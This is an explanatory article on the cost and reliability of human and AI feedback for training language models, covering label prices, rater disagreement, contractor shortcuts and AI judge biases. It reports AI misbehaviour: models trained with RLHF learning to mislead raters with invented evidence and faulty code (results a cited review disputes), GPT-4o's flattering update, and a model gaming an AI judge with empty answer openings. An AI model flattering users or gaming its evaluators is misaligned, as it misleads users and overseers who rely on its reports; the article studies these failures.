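These prices come from a company that hosts open-weight models, and they may not last. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), which compares how well people and models work out whom "they" refers to, warns that AI companies currently sell their services at a considerable loss. Even if the true cost were ten times these prices, a single-vote example would still cost half a cent.

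### What people cost

Crowdworkers can be very cheap when the task is short. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) paid people £9 an hour to decide whether German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. Labeling each comment cost about $0.083 with crowdworkers and $0.001 with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The researchers then used the labels to train small programs to detect hostile comments. For three of the four models they tried, about $28 of AI labels produced better detectors than $316 of human labels.

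Unreliable workers raise the price. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, crowdworkers nominally cost 41 cents per example, but the researchers had to pay everyone and could use only some of the answers, so each usable example cost 93 cents. Local students had a higher nominal cost, at 69 cents, but were cheaper per usable example.

Expert labels are in a higher price range. AITraining.jobs, which collects adverts from dozens of platforms, gives a median advertised rate of $50 an hour for AI training work in early December 2026 (*AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, 2026). Its *AI Training Coding Jobs* (2026) gives a median of $60 for coding. Mercor's *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* offers $50–60 to postgraduates and people with a few years' experience.

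Rates for the same profession vary widely between platforms. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* lists median rates for medical work from $37 an hour at Invisible to $180 at Handshake, and for legal work from $20 to $141. These are advertised rates, and workers may earn less. The median in the trade union survey was $15.

At $60 an hour, a programmer who takes ten minutes to compare two answers earns $10 for one label:

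$60 × 10 / 60 = $10

A lab that buys the label through a vendor pays more. If contractors receive 60–70% of what the vendor bills, as they reportedly do at Mercor, the $10 label costs the lab about $14–17. That is well over a thousand times the price of each synthetic example above, even with 32 votes per example.

Ten minutes is a plausible assumption. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), raters took 419 seconds, or about seven minutes, for a simple comparison. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers assessed AI-written legal work, and the median comparison took just under two minutes. The researchers valued the lawyers' time at $125 an hour for those hired through a data company and $1,000 an hour for those from large firms. At the other extreme, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) asked professionals to assess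 reports, spreadsheets and other work that takes an expert about seven hours to produce.

| Human judgement | Time | Hourly rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer compares two answers | 10 minutes (assumed) | $60 | $10 |
| Lawyer compares two documents | 1.92 minutes | $125 | $4 |
| Large-firm lawyer compares two documents | 1.92 minutes | $1,000 | $32 |
| Lawyer scores one document with a rubric | 4.73 minutes | $125 | $10 |
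| Professional reviews a long piece of work | 109 minutes | Median wage for the job | $86 |

Labs can get more preference pairs from each hour of human work. The raters who took 419 seconds to compare answers took only 455 when they also marked the passages they liked and disliked. A model then rewrote each disliked passage, and each rewrite created another preference pair, so a comparison yielded an average of 10.4 pairs instead of one. At $60 an hour, that lowers the human cost from about $7 a pair to 73 cents, although models wrote part of almost every pair.

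A lab can also choose more carefully which answers people compare. If raters will almost certainly prefer A to B, the lab learns little by asking them. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025), Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos value each comparison at p × (1 − p), where p is the probability that A wins. A comparison is worth 0.25 when either answer is equally likely to win, and 0.09 when one has a 90% chance. In their simulation of ranking 100 items, their method needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons, and random pairing needed more than 17,500 to beat it. Simulated raters behave more predictably than real ones, so the real saving may be smaller. The lab also has to wait for each round of results before choosing the next pairs, which is awkward when a vendor delivers data weekly.

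### When cheap labels are wrong

When votes are cheap, a lab can make up for random mistakes by buying many and taking the majority. If a judge picks the better answer 60% of the time and each vote is independent, the majority of 101 votes would be right about 98% of the time. At the price Banerjee and colleagues paid per vote, 101 votes would cost around three cents.

But suppose that on difficult legal questions the judge picks the worse answer 60% of the time, perhaps because that answer sounds more confident. The majority of 101 votes would then be wrong about 98% of the time. Extra votes would only make the lab surer of the wrong label, and a reward model trained on thousands of such labels would learn to reward confident mistakes.

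Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels are consistent but more biased. If that's right, a lab can mostly average out human mistakes by buying more labels, but those are expensive. AI labels are cheap enough to buy in huge numbers, but buying more of them won't correct their bias.

A lab should worry most about hard tasks. On the difficult pairs in *RubricBench*, some AI judges using their own rubrics did no better than guessing. A lab would learn almost nothing from such labels even if they were free, and it could waste far more on computing than it saved on raters. Mechanize estimates that five training runs on a single demanding task might cost $2,400, far more than a $10 label.

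Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI trained an automatic grader that agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. When a human review costs $86, many labs would accept that difference for routine testing. OpenAI still recommends using human experts to grade its benchmark and doesn't consider the automatic grader a full substitute.

### Costs beyond the label

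The price of $0.001 a label leaves out the work of finding good instructions for the judge. Hakimi and colleagues first asked people a single broad question about each TikTok comment. Their answers agreed so poorly that the researchers split the question in two, asking whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration and whether it portrays these groups negatively. The change helped GPT-5.2 too. It marked 30.2% of comments as hostile with the single question, often because they mentioned immigration in a negative tone, and 21.8% with the two questions.

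The lab also has to choose a judge. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) extensively tested different judges, prompts and ways of scoring before settling on a method. A larger, more expensive model may not match people better. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), several models marked 56 student projects that teaching assistants had already marked out of 100. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 differed from the assistants' marks by 41 points on average, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 by 14.

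Opus may still be the better judge for training. It was much harsher than the teaching assistants, but its marks had a correlation of 0.74 with theirs, compared with 0.46 for Haiku, so it was better at telling strong projects from weak ones. A preference pair records only which answer is better, so harshness that applies equally to both answers doesn't affect it. In the legal study by Yang and colleagues, though, the smaller model ranked work more like the experts did. Comparisons by GPT-5.4-mini had an average rank correlation of 0.611 with the lawyers' order, compared with 0.375 for GPT-5.4.

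A lab can find this out only by having people judge some of the same work. Hakimi and colleagues collected 4,350 human judgements for the comments they used in testing, more than the 3,800 they used for training. If the judges are experts, this check could cost far more than the AI labels. If three programmers each compare 500 pairs at $10 per comparison, the check costs $15,000, while 100,000 single-vote AI labels at $0.0005 each would cost $50. The lab may have to repeat the check when it changes the AI judge or the task.

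Using a model to judge hard work can also be expensive. At $15 per million tokens, the price Mechanize assumed, a judge that uses 20,000 tokens per verdict costs 30 cents each time. Thirty-two votes would cost $9.60, about as much as the programmer. If the judge scores every answer during training, the cost adds up even with one vote per answer. The small rubric experiment in *Autorubric* scored 12,800 answers for about $12. At 30 cents each, scoring that many would cost $3,840.

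A common compromise is to have a model label most pairs and send the hardest to people, which Lambert says works best in some broader tests. Suppose a lab has 100,000 pairs and pays experts $10 per pair to label 5% of them. The experts cost $50,000, and the model labels the other 95,000 pairs for about $48. The total is 95% less than the cost of using experts for every pair, and more than 99% of it goes to the experts.

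## How reliable are the human ratings being replaced?

Before replacing its raters with a judge model, a lab usually checks how often the model agrees with them. But raters also disagree with each other, and some of their agreement is due to chance, since two people guessing at random which of two answers was better would agree half the time.

### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

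kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

Suppose two raters sort 100 answers into safe and unsafe, and each calls 90 of them safe. They agree on 82 safe answers and 2 unsafe ones, so their observed agreement is 84%. If each had assigned their 90 safe and 10 unsafe labels at random, they would be expected to agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. Although the raters agreed on 84% of the answers overall, they agreed on only two of the ten that each flagged as unsafe.

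Raters in Lee and colleagues' experiment agreed on summaries 73–77% of the time. With about 50% agreement expected by chance, kappa is roughly 0.46 to 0.54. Labs seldom publish such figures. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 review which found that most major RLHF papers left agreement statistics out of their methods sections.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

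Jafari and colleagues tested whether experts rate more reliably. They asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 answers from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and eating disorders. After spending 90 minutes practising with the rubric and discussing their differences, the psychiatrists separately scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including empathy, likelihood of harm, and how clearly the model explained its limits.

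The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers. By convention, anything below 0.40 is poor. The psychiatrists' agreement ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight factors. For all the ratings combined, it was 0.269, so about 73% of the variation came from the raters and from measurement error. The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers involving hallucinations, suicide and self-harm, and least about ADHD.

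The lowest figure was for how well the model explained its limits. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave 92% of the answers a 2 and explained in interviews that to score high, the model had to remind the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. C gave a 2 to 96% of the answers that A gave a 4. Expert B cared more about whether the user would seek help, and worried that a safe but cold answer might make someone close the chat.

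Psychiatrists disagree about diagnoses too. Field trials of DSM-5, the American manual of mental disorders, found kappas (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) from 0.20 to 0.78, depending on the diagnosis. Raters of chatbot answers know much less about the user than psychiatrists know about a patient. Expert B said there is no objective test for a good response.

With only three raters, all trained in the United States, the study can show that experts sometimes disagree this much, but not how often. Nobody rated the same answer twice, so we can't tell whether each psychiatrist was consistent. The intraclass correlation also counts a difference in strictness as disagreement, although a consistently strict rater would still prefer the same answer in each pair. Using preference pairs wouldn't fully resolve the disagreement about explaining limits, because Expert C gave nearly every answer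 a 2 and would have had no preference in most pairs.

### Errors and values

Adding raters can reduce the effect of independent mistakes, but averaging works badly when raters understand an answer but want different things from it. Expert A's 4 and Expert C's 2 average to 3, a score neither would give.

Preference pairs hide the same problem. Suppose 60 of 100 psychiatrists prefer an answer that reminds the user they are talking to an AI, and 40 firmly prefer one that doesn't. The reward model learns a gap of about 0.41 between the two scores, the same gap it would learn if all 100 slightly preferred the reminder and each chose it 60% of the time. The lab could measure the split more precisely by hiring another thousand psychiatrists, but it would still have to decide which group to follow.

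Raters sometimes disagree because the material is ambiguous. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 American crowd workers labelled political and social texts that human coders had already labelled. Two workers were 10 percentage points more likely to disagree on texts that had split the coders than on texts the coders had labelled unanimously. A lab that discards pairs because raters disagree may therefore lose ambiguous cases along with careless work.

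### Confident answers

Raters can also share a bias, and averaging their ratings won't remove it. In the classic experiment, run when chatbots were much weaker, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, 2023) had one group of crowd workers score answers for overall quality and another mark specific errors in them. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors, and details that contradicted the request, lowered it much less.

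The researchers then gave models hidden instructions to answer either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or cautiously. They carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error. The crowd workers missed more errors than the researchers did, especially in assertive answers. The workers also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer.

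Carelessness doesn't explain this well. In the first experiment, the researchers planted some answers written for a different question, and the workers correctly scored them lower more than 97% of the time. The workers also marked these answers as less factually accurate, although they were told to judge accuracy independently of the question. Their overall impression of an answer seems to have affected their judgement of its details.

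Assertive answers generally got higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Good answers may tend to sound more confident, so the correlation doesn't prove that confidence raised the scores. But Llama 2, which Meta had trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers the workers rated equally good. Hosking and colleagues treat that as preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models sound more confident.

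### Answers that raters can't check

A year later, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model could learn to exploit raters' weaknesses. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Evaluators with experience in reading and question-answering then had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the story in front of them. In the other, computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked.

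The researchers trained the question-answering model separately with two reward models, one trained on users' general preferences from the website Chatbot Arena and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because the students typically wrote only two or three simple tests.

| Task | Rise in human approval | Human errors before RLHF | Human errors after RLHF |
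|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models got better at winning approval but hardly any better at the tasks. They invented evidence or cherry-picked it from the stories, and wrote faulty programs that were hard to read but passed simple tests.

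These results are now in serious doubt. For *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the original code and found that it cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to find the right answer. The reward models never saw the stories. A model trained under these conditions can learn only to sound correct. After they supplied the full stories and switched to a newer Llama model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared.

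Chandna and colleagues reran only the version with the general reward model and didn't repeat the tests on people. The programming task had a milder form of the same fault, which cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. They still think that training on human feedback can give models an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that this experiment shows how often it happens in practice.

The evaluators' performance before RLHF doesn't depend on the faulty training. With three minutes and a long story, they were wrong about 41–43% of the time on questions with two possible answers. This was only slightly better than guessing, which would have been wrong 50% of the time, even though they could earn twice as much for a correct judgement.

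### Flattery and the GPT-4o update

Wen and colleagues cite earlier research that found raters reward flattery, confidence and length. In the best-known failure involving flattery, the feedback came from ChatGPT's users, who weren't paid raters.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

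OpenAI's automatic tests had looked good, and most of the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users and launched the update. It later called this "the wrong call" and promised to test for flattery and give its testers' impressions more weight.

The episode is good evidence against treating users' approval as a measure of quality. It's weaker evidence against paid raters, who have guidelines and usually aren't judging advice about their own lives. OpenAI doesn't say how much of its main reward signal came from such raters. User votes have failed elsewhere too. Reddit scores, for example, made Banerjee and colleagues' models worse. By 2026 OpenAI was paying Project Lily's contractors to look for flattery.

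### Contractors who use chatbots

All these experiments rely on the assumption that paid raters make their own judgements. In September 2026 Cox reported that vendors had dismissed several contractors on OpenAI projects for using AI. One contractor said that in a group of thousands "there are tons that have been caught". Another said that reviewers post examples in Slack channels to ask whether AI wrote them, and that "usually the answer is yes".

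OpenAI's contractors can't easily prove a suspicion that someone used AI. Their instructions forbid AI detection tools as unreliable, so reviewers look for repeated words, odd punctuation and work finished very quickly. Mercor told Cox that its contracts prohibit the use of language models, that it invests heavily in detecting their use, and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

Nobody has published a reliable figure for how often workers at data vendors use AI to write their answers. Researchers who use crowd workers have studied the problem more openly. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had paid crowd workers for written answers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed answers written with AI. The figure was 60% among researchers with more than five years' experience, so some of the others may have missed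 it. Nine respondents admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey itself. Earlier studies cited in the paper found that roughly a third of crowd workers use language models for writing.

These figures apply to written answers, where the style can reveal that a chatbot was used. A preference label records only a choice between A and B, so a contractor can paste both answers into a chatbot and copy its verdict without leaving any sign in the label. Some of the human feedback that labs buy may therefore already be AI feedback.

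A lab whose contractors copy a model's verdicts pays human rates for the model's judgement, without choosing the model, writing its instructions or swapping the order of the answers. The lab may also use these labels to decide whether its own judge model is good enough. Suppose the judge agrees with people 75% of the time, but contractors copied a fifth of the supposedly human labels from the same model. The lab would measure 80% agreement (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.80) and overestimate the judge.

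AI suggestions can influence human labels even when people don't simply copy them. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 people labelled texts, some of whom saw AI suggestions on screen. The suggestions didn't make them faster, but made them more confident and moved their labels towards the model's. When the researchers used these labels to grade a model, its score on some categories rose by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1.

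### Raters who sabotage the work

Cox also spoke to a contractor who had worked for various AI companies and either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst ones. The contractor felt guilty about training AI but doubted that the sabotage made much difference when hundreds of others were rating the same kind of material.

Suppose honest raters pick the better answer 80% of the time, and 5% of raters always choose the answer they think is worse. Overall accuracy falls from 80% to 77% (0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77). A lab may hardly notice the drop in a large project, but a single saboteur could ruin a specialist dataset with only a few raters.

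### Pay, deadlines and monitoring

Vendors' working conditions give raters reasons to cut corners. In the survey published by Communications Workers of America, more than half of the workers who had a target time for each task said it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% regularly got tasks they hadn't been trained enough to do. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) quotes an investigation into people who rate Google's AI for the contractor GlobalLogic, at wages starting from $16 an hour. Ten of Google's AI trainers complained of tightening deadlines and worried that the product wasn't safe.

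Better-paid contractors describe similar pressure. 凤凰网 reports that Chris, a television writer, worked for Mercor under software that timed him to the second. He had seen colleagues disappear from projects after admitting that a task had taken too long, so he read the instructions with the timer off and finished difficult tasks unpaid. His recorded times would have made the deadlines look more reasonable than they were. The retail specialist who asked chatbots for help also switched off the monitoring software. She then had another chatbot check whether her prompt sounded like AI and, if so, make it sound more human. An excerpt from the original feature, posted on the blog Almost Social (2026), describes workers swapping tips on Slack for staying awake because nobody would tell them how long the tasks would last.

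These are workers' own accounts, and the vendors argue that they need monitoring to record hours accurately and prevent cheating. But exhausted people working against a clock are unlikely to check facts carefully.

Paying raters more may not be enough to make their ratings reliable. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,784 people checked emissions figures that they believed an AI had extracted from company reports. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged, which took more work, accepted more wrong figures. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. Earlier studies of pay had mixed results, and higher fixed pay didn't reliably produce better labels.

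### Would better raters solve it?

Vendors usually answer that they now sell vetted experts with clear guidelines instead of anonymous crowds. Some evidence supports this. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* had to discard the work of 23 of its 41 crowd workers. Local students got 80.8% of the examples right and did better than crowd workers who called themselves experts in English. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, crowd workers agreed with the human coders less than the coders agreed with each other. At OpenAI, expert testers sensed a problem with GPT-4o that users had missed.

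Hosking and colleagues expected precise instructions, plenty of examples and a trained group of raters to reduce but not eliminate the bias they found. Hakimi and colleagues also had to make their question about TikTok comments more precise.

Vetting only works if the person who passed the checks does the rating. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, a reporter joined a messaging group whose organiser offered "verified" accounts for Scale's Outlier platform that were registered in the United States, Canada and the Philippines. A buyer could presumably do the work under someone else's name and qualifications.

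Even experts with a good rubric can disagree, as the three psychiatrists did. Expertise and training help most with questions that have a right answer, such as whether a dose is safe. They help less when experts disagree about what a chatbot ought to do. Jafari and colleagues doubt that longer practice sessions would have fixed the disagreement, and warn that the psychiatrists might only have learned to conform. They suggest asking experts to state their approach before they start rating, and keeping each expert's scores separate. The developer of a crisis hotline could then give more weight to experts whose approach suits people in immediate danger. A lab with a general chatbot has a harder choice, because it can't know whether the next user is curious about coping strategies or in a crisis.

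## How accurate and how biased is AI feedback?

The three psychiatrists who rated chatbot answers disagreed so much that no judge model could have matched all of them. Researchers therefore usually test whether a judge model agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. When a question has a known right answer, they can check the model's rating against that answer.

### Where judges match people

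GPT-6 Astra scores research ideas about as reliably as an expert does. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 ideas on six dimensions, including novelty and importance. Their scores correlated with each other at 0.57 on average, and Astra's correlated with theirs at 0.59. Weaker models agreed less with the experts, with Qwen3.8-27B the lowest at 0.43. Astra fell short of the experts' agreement with each other only on soundness, the dimension they agreed on least. Astra also generated the ideas, so the result doesn't show how well it would judge another model's work.

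*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) reports a similar result for comparisons of AI-written research reports. Two experts agreed on the better report 58% of the time, and the AI judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time. But the comparison used only ten pairs of reports, and the margin of error for the judge's figure runs from 54% to 80%.

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior—and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that, on subjective questions, well-prompted judges generally agree with people at least as much as people agree with each other. A broader test gave more mixed results. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) tried 18 judge models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. For each item, it replaced one of three people's labels at random with the judge's and checked whether agreement within the group fell.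 It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but can handle more than two raters.

A judge passes if it clearly doesn't raise disagreement by more than 10%. If three people have an agreement of 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so agreement in the group that includes the judge has to stay above 0.56. The table shows agreement on some of the text datasets for two of the judges.

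| Task | People only | With Gemini-3.1 Pro | With GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of restaurant reviews | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Quality of summaries | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Better of two chatbot answers | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Persuasiveness | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| A dataset called Loneliness | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.38 |

The task mattered more than the choice of judge. All 11 text judges passed on restaurant reviews, and none passed on persuasiveness or on Loneliness, where people agreed almost perfectly. Overall, judges passed in 71 of 201 cases, or 35%. Counting each judge's best result from up to five ways of prompting it raised the pass rate to 47%, but also gave each judge more chances to pass by luck. By that count, Gemini-3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17.

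Passing the test means little when people hardly agree with each other. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2, and most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs, such as images and speech, had lower agreement than that.

### Specialist work and other languages

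AI judges can be good at one part of a specialist's job and bad at another. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested GPT-4o-generation models on photographs of skin lesions. The models could replace human raters for features involving colour, such as a bluish glow, but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders, which doctors also use to recognise melanoma. In another dataset, experts had rated chatbots' emotional support for queer teenagers on ten aspects. Every model passed on sensitivity but failed on four other aspects, often ones that required more emotional intelligence or understanding of context. Newer models may do better on both datasets.

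Medical researchers increasingly use AI judges, though the judges' accuracy and bias are still unsettled. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found 7 studies using them in 2024, 81 in 2025, and 46 in the first two months of 2026.

In law, *AppellateGen* (2026) had four legal experts review 50 AI-written appeal judgments that a judge model had also scored. The model's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.77 for whether the verdict was consistent with the reference, but only 0.45 for whether the facts were, a difference that an average score would hide.

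AI judges may also do worse in languages and legal systems that were less common in their training data. For *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (2026), three experts in Chinese law rated 200 cases, and the ratings from Qwen3-32B, a Chinese open-weight model, matched theirs more closely than GPT-4o's did. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o was trained on fewer Chinese legal texts. The test can't separate the effect of the language from that of the legal system, and GPT-4o is an old model. GPT-5.2 had little trouble with German in Hakimi and colleagues' experiment with TikTok comments. Neither study provides much evidence about languages with far less written material.

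### Answers that can be checked

Some benchmarks don't rely on human opinion. JudgeBench includes 350 pairs of GPT-4o answers to questions in subjects such as mathematics and programming. The labels come from outside checks of which answer is right, not from crowd workers (*RTLC*, 2026). A judge that guesses will be right half the time.

Even a good AI judge's accuracy varies a lot between benchmarks. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested a strong commercial model on several public benchmarks and measured accuracy between 61.5% and 86.8%.

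Judges can also be poor at finding mistakes in mathematical proofs. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) pairs correct formal proofs with versions that contain deliberate errors. Judging one proof at a time, Claude Opus 4.5 was right 52–78% of the time, depending on the type of error, and GPT-5.2 was right 34–52%. Models have since become far better at mathematics, so the best judges would probably do better now. A lab also has little need for a judge here, because a program can check every step of a formal proof.

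### Contested values

A judge that agrees with most people can still be wrong for the rest when people want different things from an answer. Omar and colleagues tested 11 text judges on DICES-350, a set of chatbot conversations that people from different backgrounds had rated for safety. With their best prompts, four of the judges passed when compared with all the raters together. The researchers then repeated the test within 13 groups defined by age, education, gender or race. Only Gemma-3-12B, a small open-weight model, passed in every group. Gemini-3.1 Pro and two GPT-5.6 models failed among Latinx raters. The combined test did not show this difference between groups, though part of it may be noise because the tests within groups use fewer labels.

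An ordinary reward model gives each answer a single score, so if 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, training pushes the language model towards A for everyone. A better judge wouldn't solve this problem. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes training several reward models, so that the share that scores A above B matches the share of people who prefer A, which in this example would be three out of five. The lab would then train a version of its language model on each reward model, and could show users a range of answers or let them choose a version.

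The researchers prove that a small set of reward models can come close to the real split in people's preferences. Finding a perfect match is computationally intractable, even in a very simple case, but their practical method matched people's preferences more closely than the best possible single reward model. The method needs several people's opinions on each pair, so a lab that used it might have to buy more human feedback.

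### Shared mistakes

If five independent human raters are each right 65% of the time, their majority vote is right about 76% of the time, because three of them seldom make a mistake on the same pair. An AI judge that is right 75% of the time is much more accurate than any one of them. But if it makes the same mistakes each time, asking it repeatedly doesn't raise its accuracy, and the five raters together do slightly better.

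The lab could combine several judges instead, but this works only if they make different mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared judges on 400 pairs from the benchmark RewardBench. Leading models were more accurate than open-weight ones, but also more likely to be wrong about the same pairs. The average correlation between judges' errors was 0.36 higher among the GPT, Claude and Grok models than among the open-weight judges.

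A common approximation shows how much this matters. If n equally good judges have errors with an average correlation of c, then:

effective number of independent judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × c)

Six judges with a correlation of 0.5 provide about as much information as 1.7 independent ones (6 / 3.5), so a lab that sees all six agree may be much more confident than it should be.

Adding weaker judges made the panel's errors more varied but did not make it more accurate. The errors of leading and open-weight judges had a correlation of only 0.07, but a panel that mixed them was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok. On 300 pairs about safety, the leading models lost most of their accuracy advantage. Some of the errors they share may be mistakes in the benchmark, since a label that several strong models reject is sometimes wrong.

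AI judges can also make the same mistakes as people. Hosking and colleagues found that crowd workers missed errors in confidently written answers. A judge that misses the same errors will agree with the crowd workers and look reliable. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect this because it compares judges only with human labels.

### Order, length and style

Some AI judges choose a different answer when the order of the same two answers is swapped. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares a judge called JEV with GPT-6 on about 4,500 pairs of answers. JEV reversed its choice in 8.5% of pairs and GPT-6 in 2.0%. Overall, JEV chose the answer shown first 51.5% of the time, which means its reversals favoured the first position about twice as often as the second.

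Lee and colleagues averaged the judge's verdicts from both orders of the answers, which removes the advantage of coming first but requires twice as many verdicts. Averaging won't help if the judge prefers the wrong answer in both positions.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) cites studies in which AI judges preferred longer answers, and answers containing lists, regardless of quality. CLM, an open model that compares numerical representations of texts, did not favour longer answers. It chose the longer answer 47.6% of the time, and 45.3% of the time when the shorter one was right. But it was right only 47.5% of the time on JudgeBench, no better than guessing, so a judge without a preference for length can still fail to recognise correct answers.

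In testing, researchers can estimate how an answer would have done if both answers had been the same length, as Lee and colleagues did for their human evaluators. A lab can also make sure that the better answer in its training pairs isn't usually the longer one.

In the benchmark RM-Bench, hard pairs set a plain correct answer against a more elaborate wrong one, and easy pairs do the reverse. A judge biased toward elaborate answers will do well on the easy pairs and badly on the hard ones, so comparing the two scores reveals a bias that the average could hide.

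Explanations can mislead AI judges as much as formatting can. In *FormalRewardBench*, the small judge model Con-J-Qwen2-7B was right 94% of the time on one type of faulty proof. When the fault came with a justification in ordinary language, it was right only 20% of the time, compared with 68% for Claude Opus 4.5.

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained specifically to judge as smaller, more accurate and less prone to common biases than leading models with a good prompt. Prompt design can also affect a judge's accuracy. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Terra was right 99.6% of the time with a basic prompt design and 83.5% with a longer one. With the longer design, it made 41 mistakes, all by being too harsh. Claude Sonnet 5 was right about 97% of the time with both designs.

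### Preference for familiar answers

AI judges also tend to rate their own answers above other models' answers, according to earlier studies cited by Dorner and colleagues. This can happen even when a model doesn't recognise its own writing, because a model that has learned a falsehood will mark as correct any answer that repeats it.

This can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. Models A and B both get all of those right, plus some that the judge gets wrong, so A gets 85% right in total and B gets 90%. The judge agrees with A on the 80% they both get right and the 15% they both get wrong, so it gives A a score of 95%. It agrees with B on the same 80% but on only 10% that they both get wrong, so B scores 90%, lower than A, even though B is the better model.

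Dorner and colleagues saw much the same effect with real answers. They used GPT-4, which was right 84% of the time on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, to mark Claude Sonnet and invented versions of it with some of its mistakes corrected. Each invented version was therefore definitely better than the original, but GPT-4's marks badly distorted the ranking of these models.

A lab can avoid the most obvious version of this bias by using a judge from a different family than the model it is training. That doesn't fully solve the problem if leading models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

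### Blank answers that pass

Researchers at Princeton, the University of Virginia and the Chinese company Tencent found another weakness when a training run collapsed. An AI judge was rewarding a model for answers that matched the correct ones. The model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens because it had learned to write only an opening such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step", and the judge kept marking these openings as correct.

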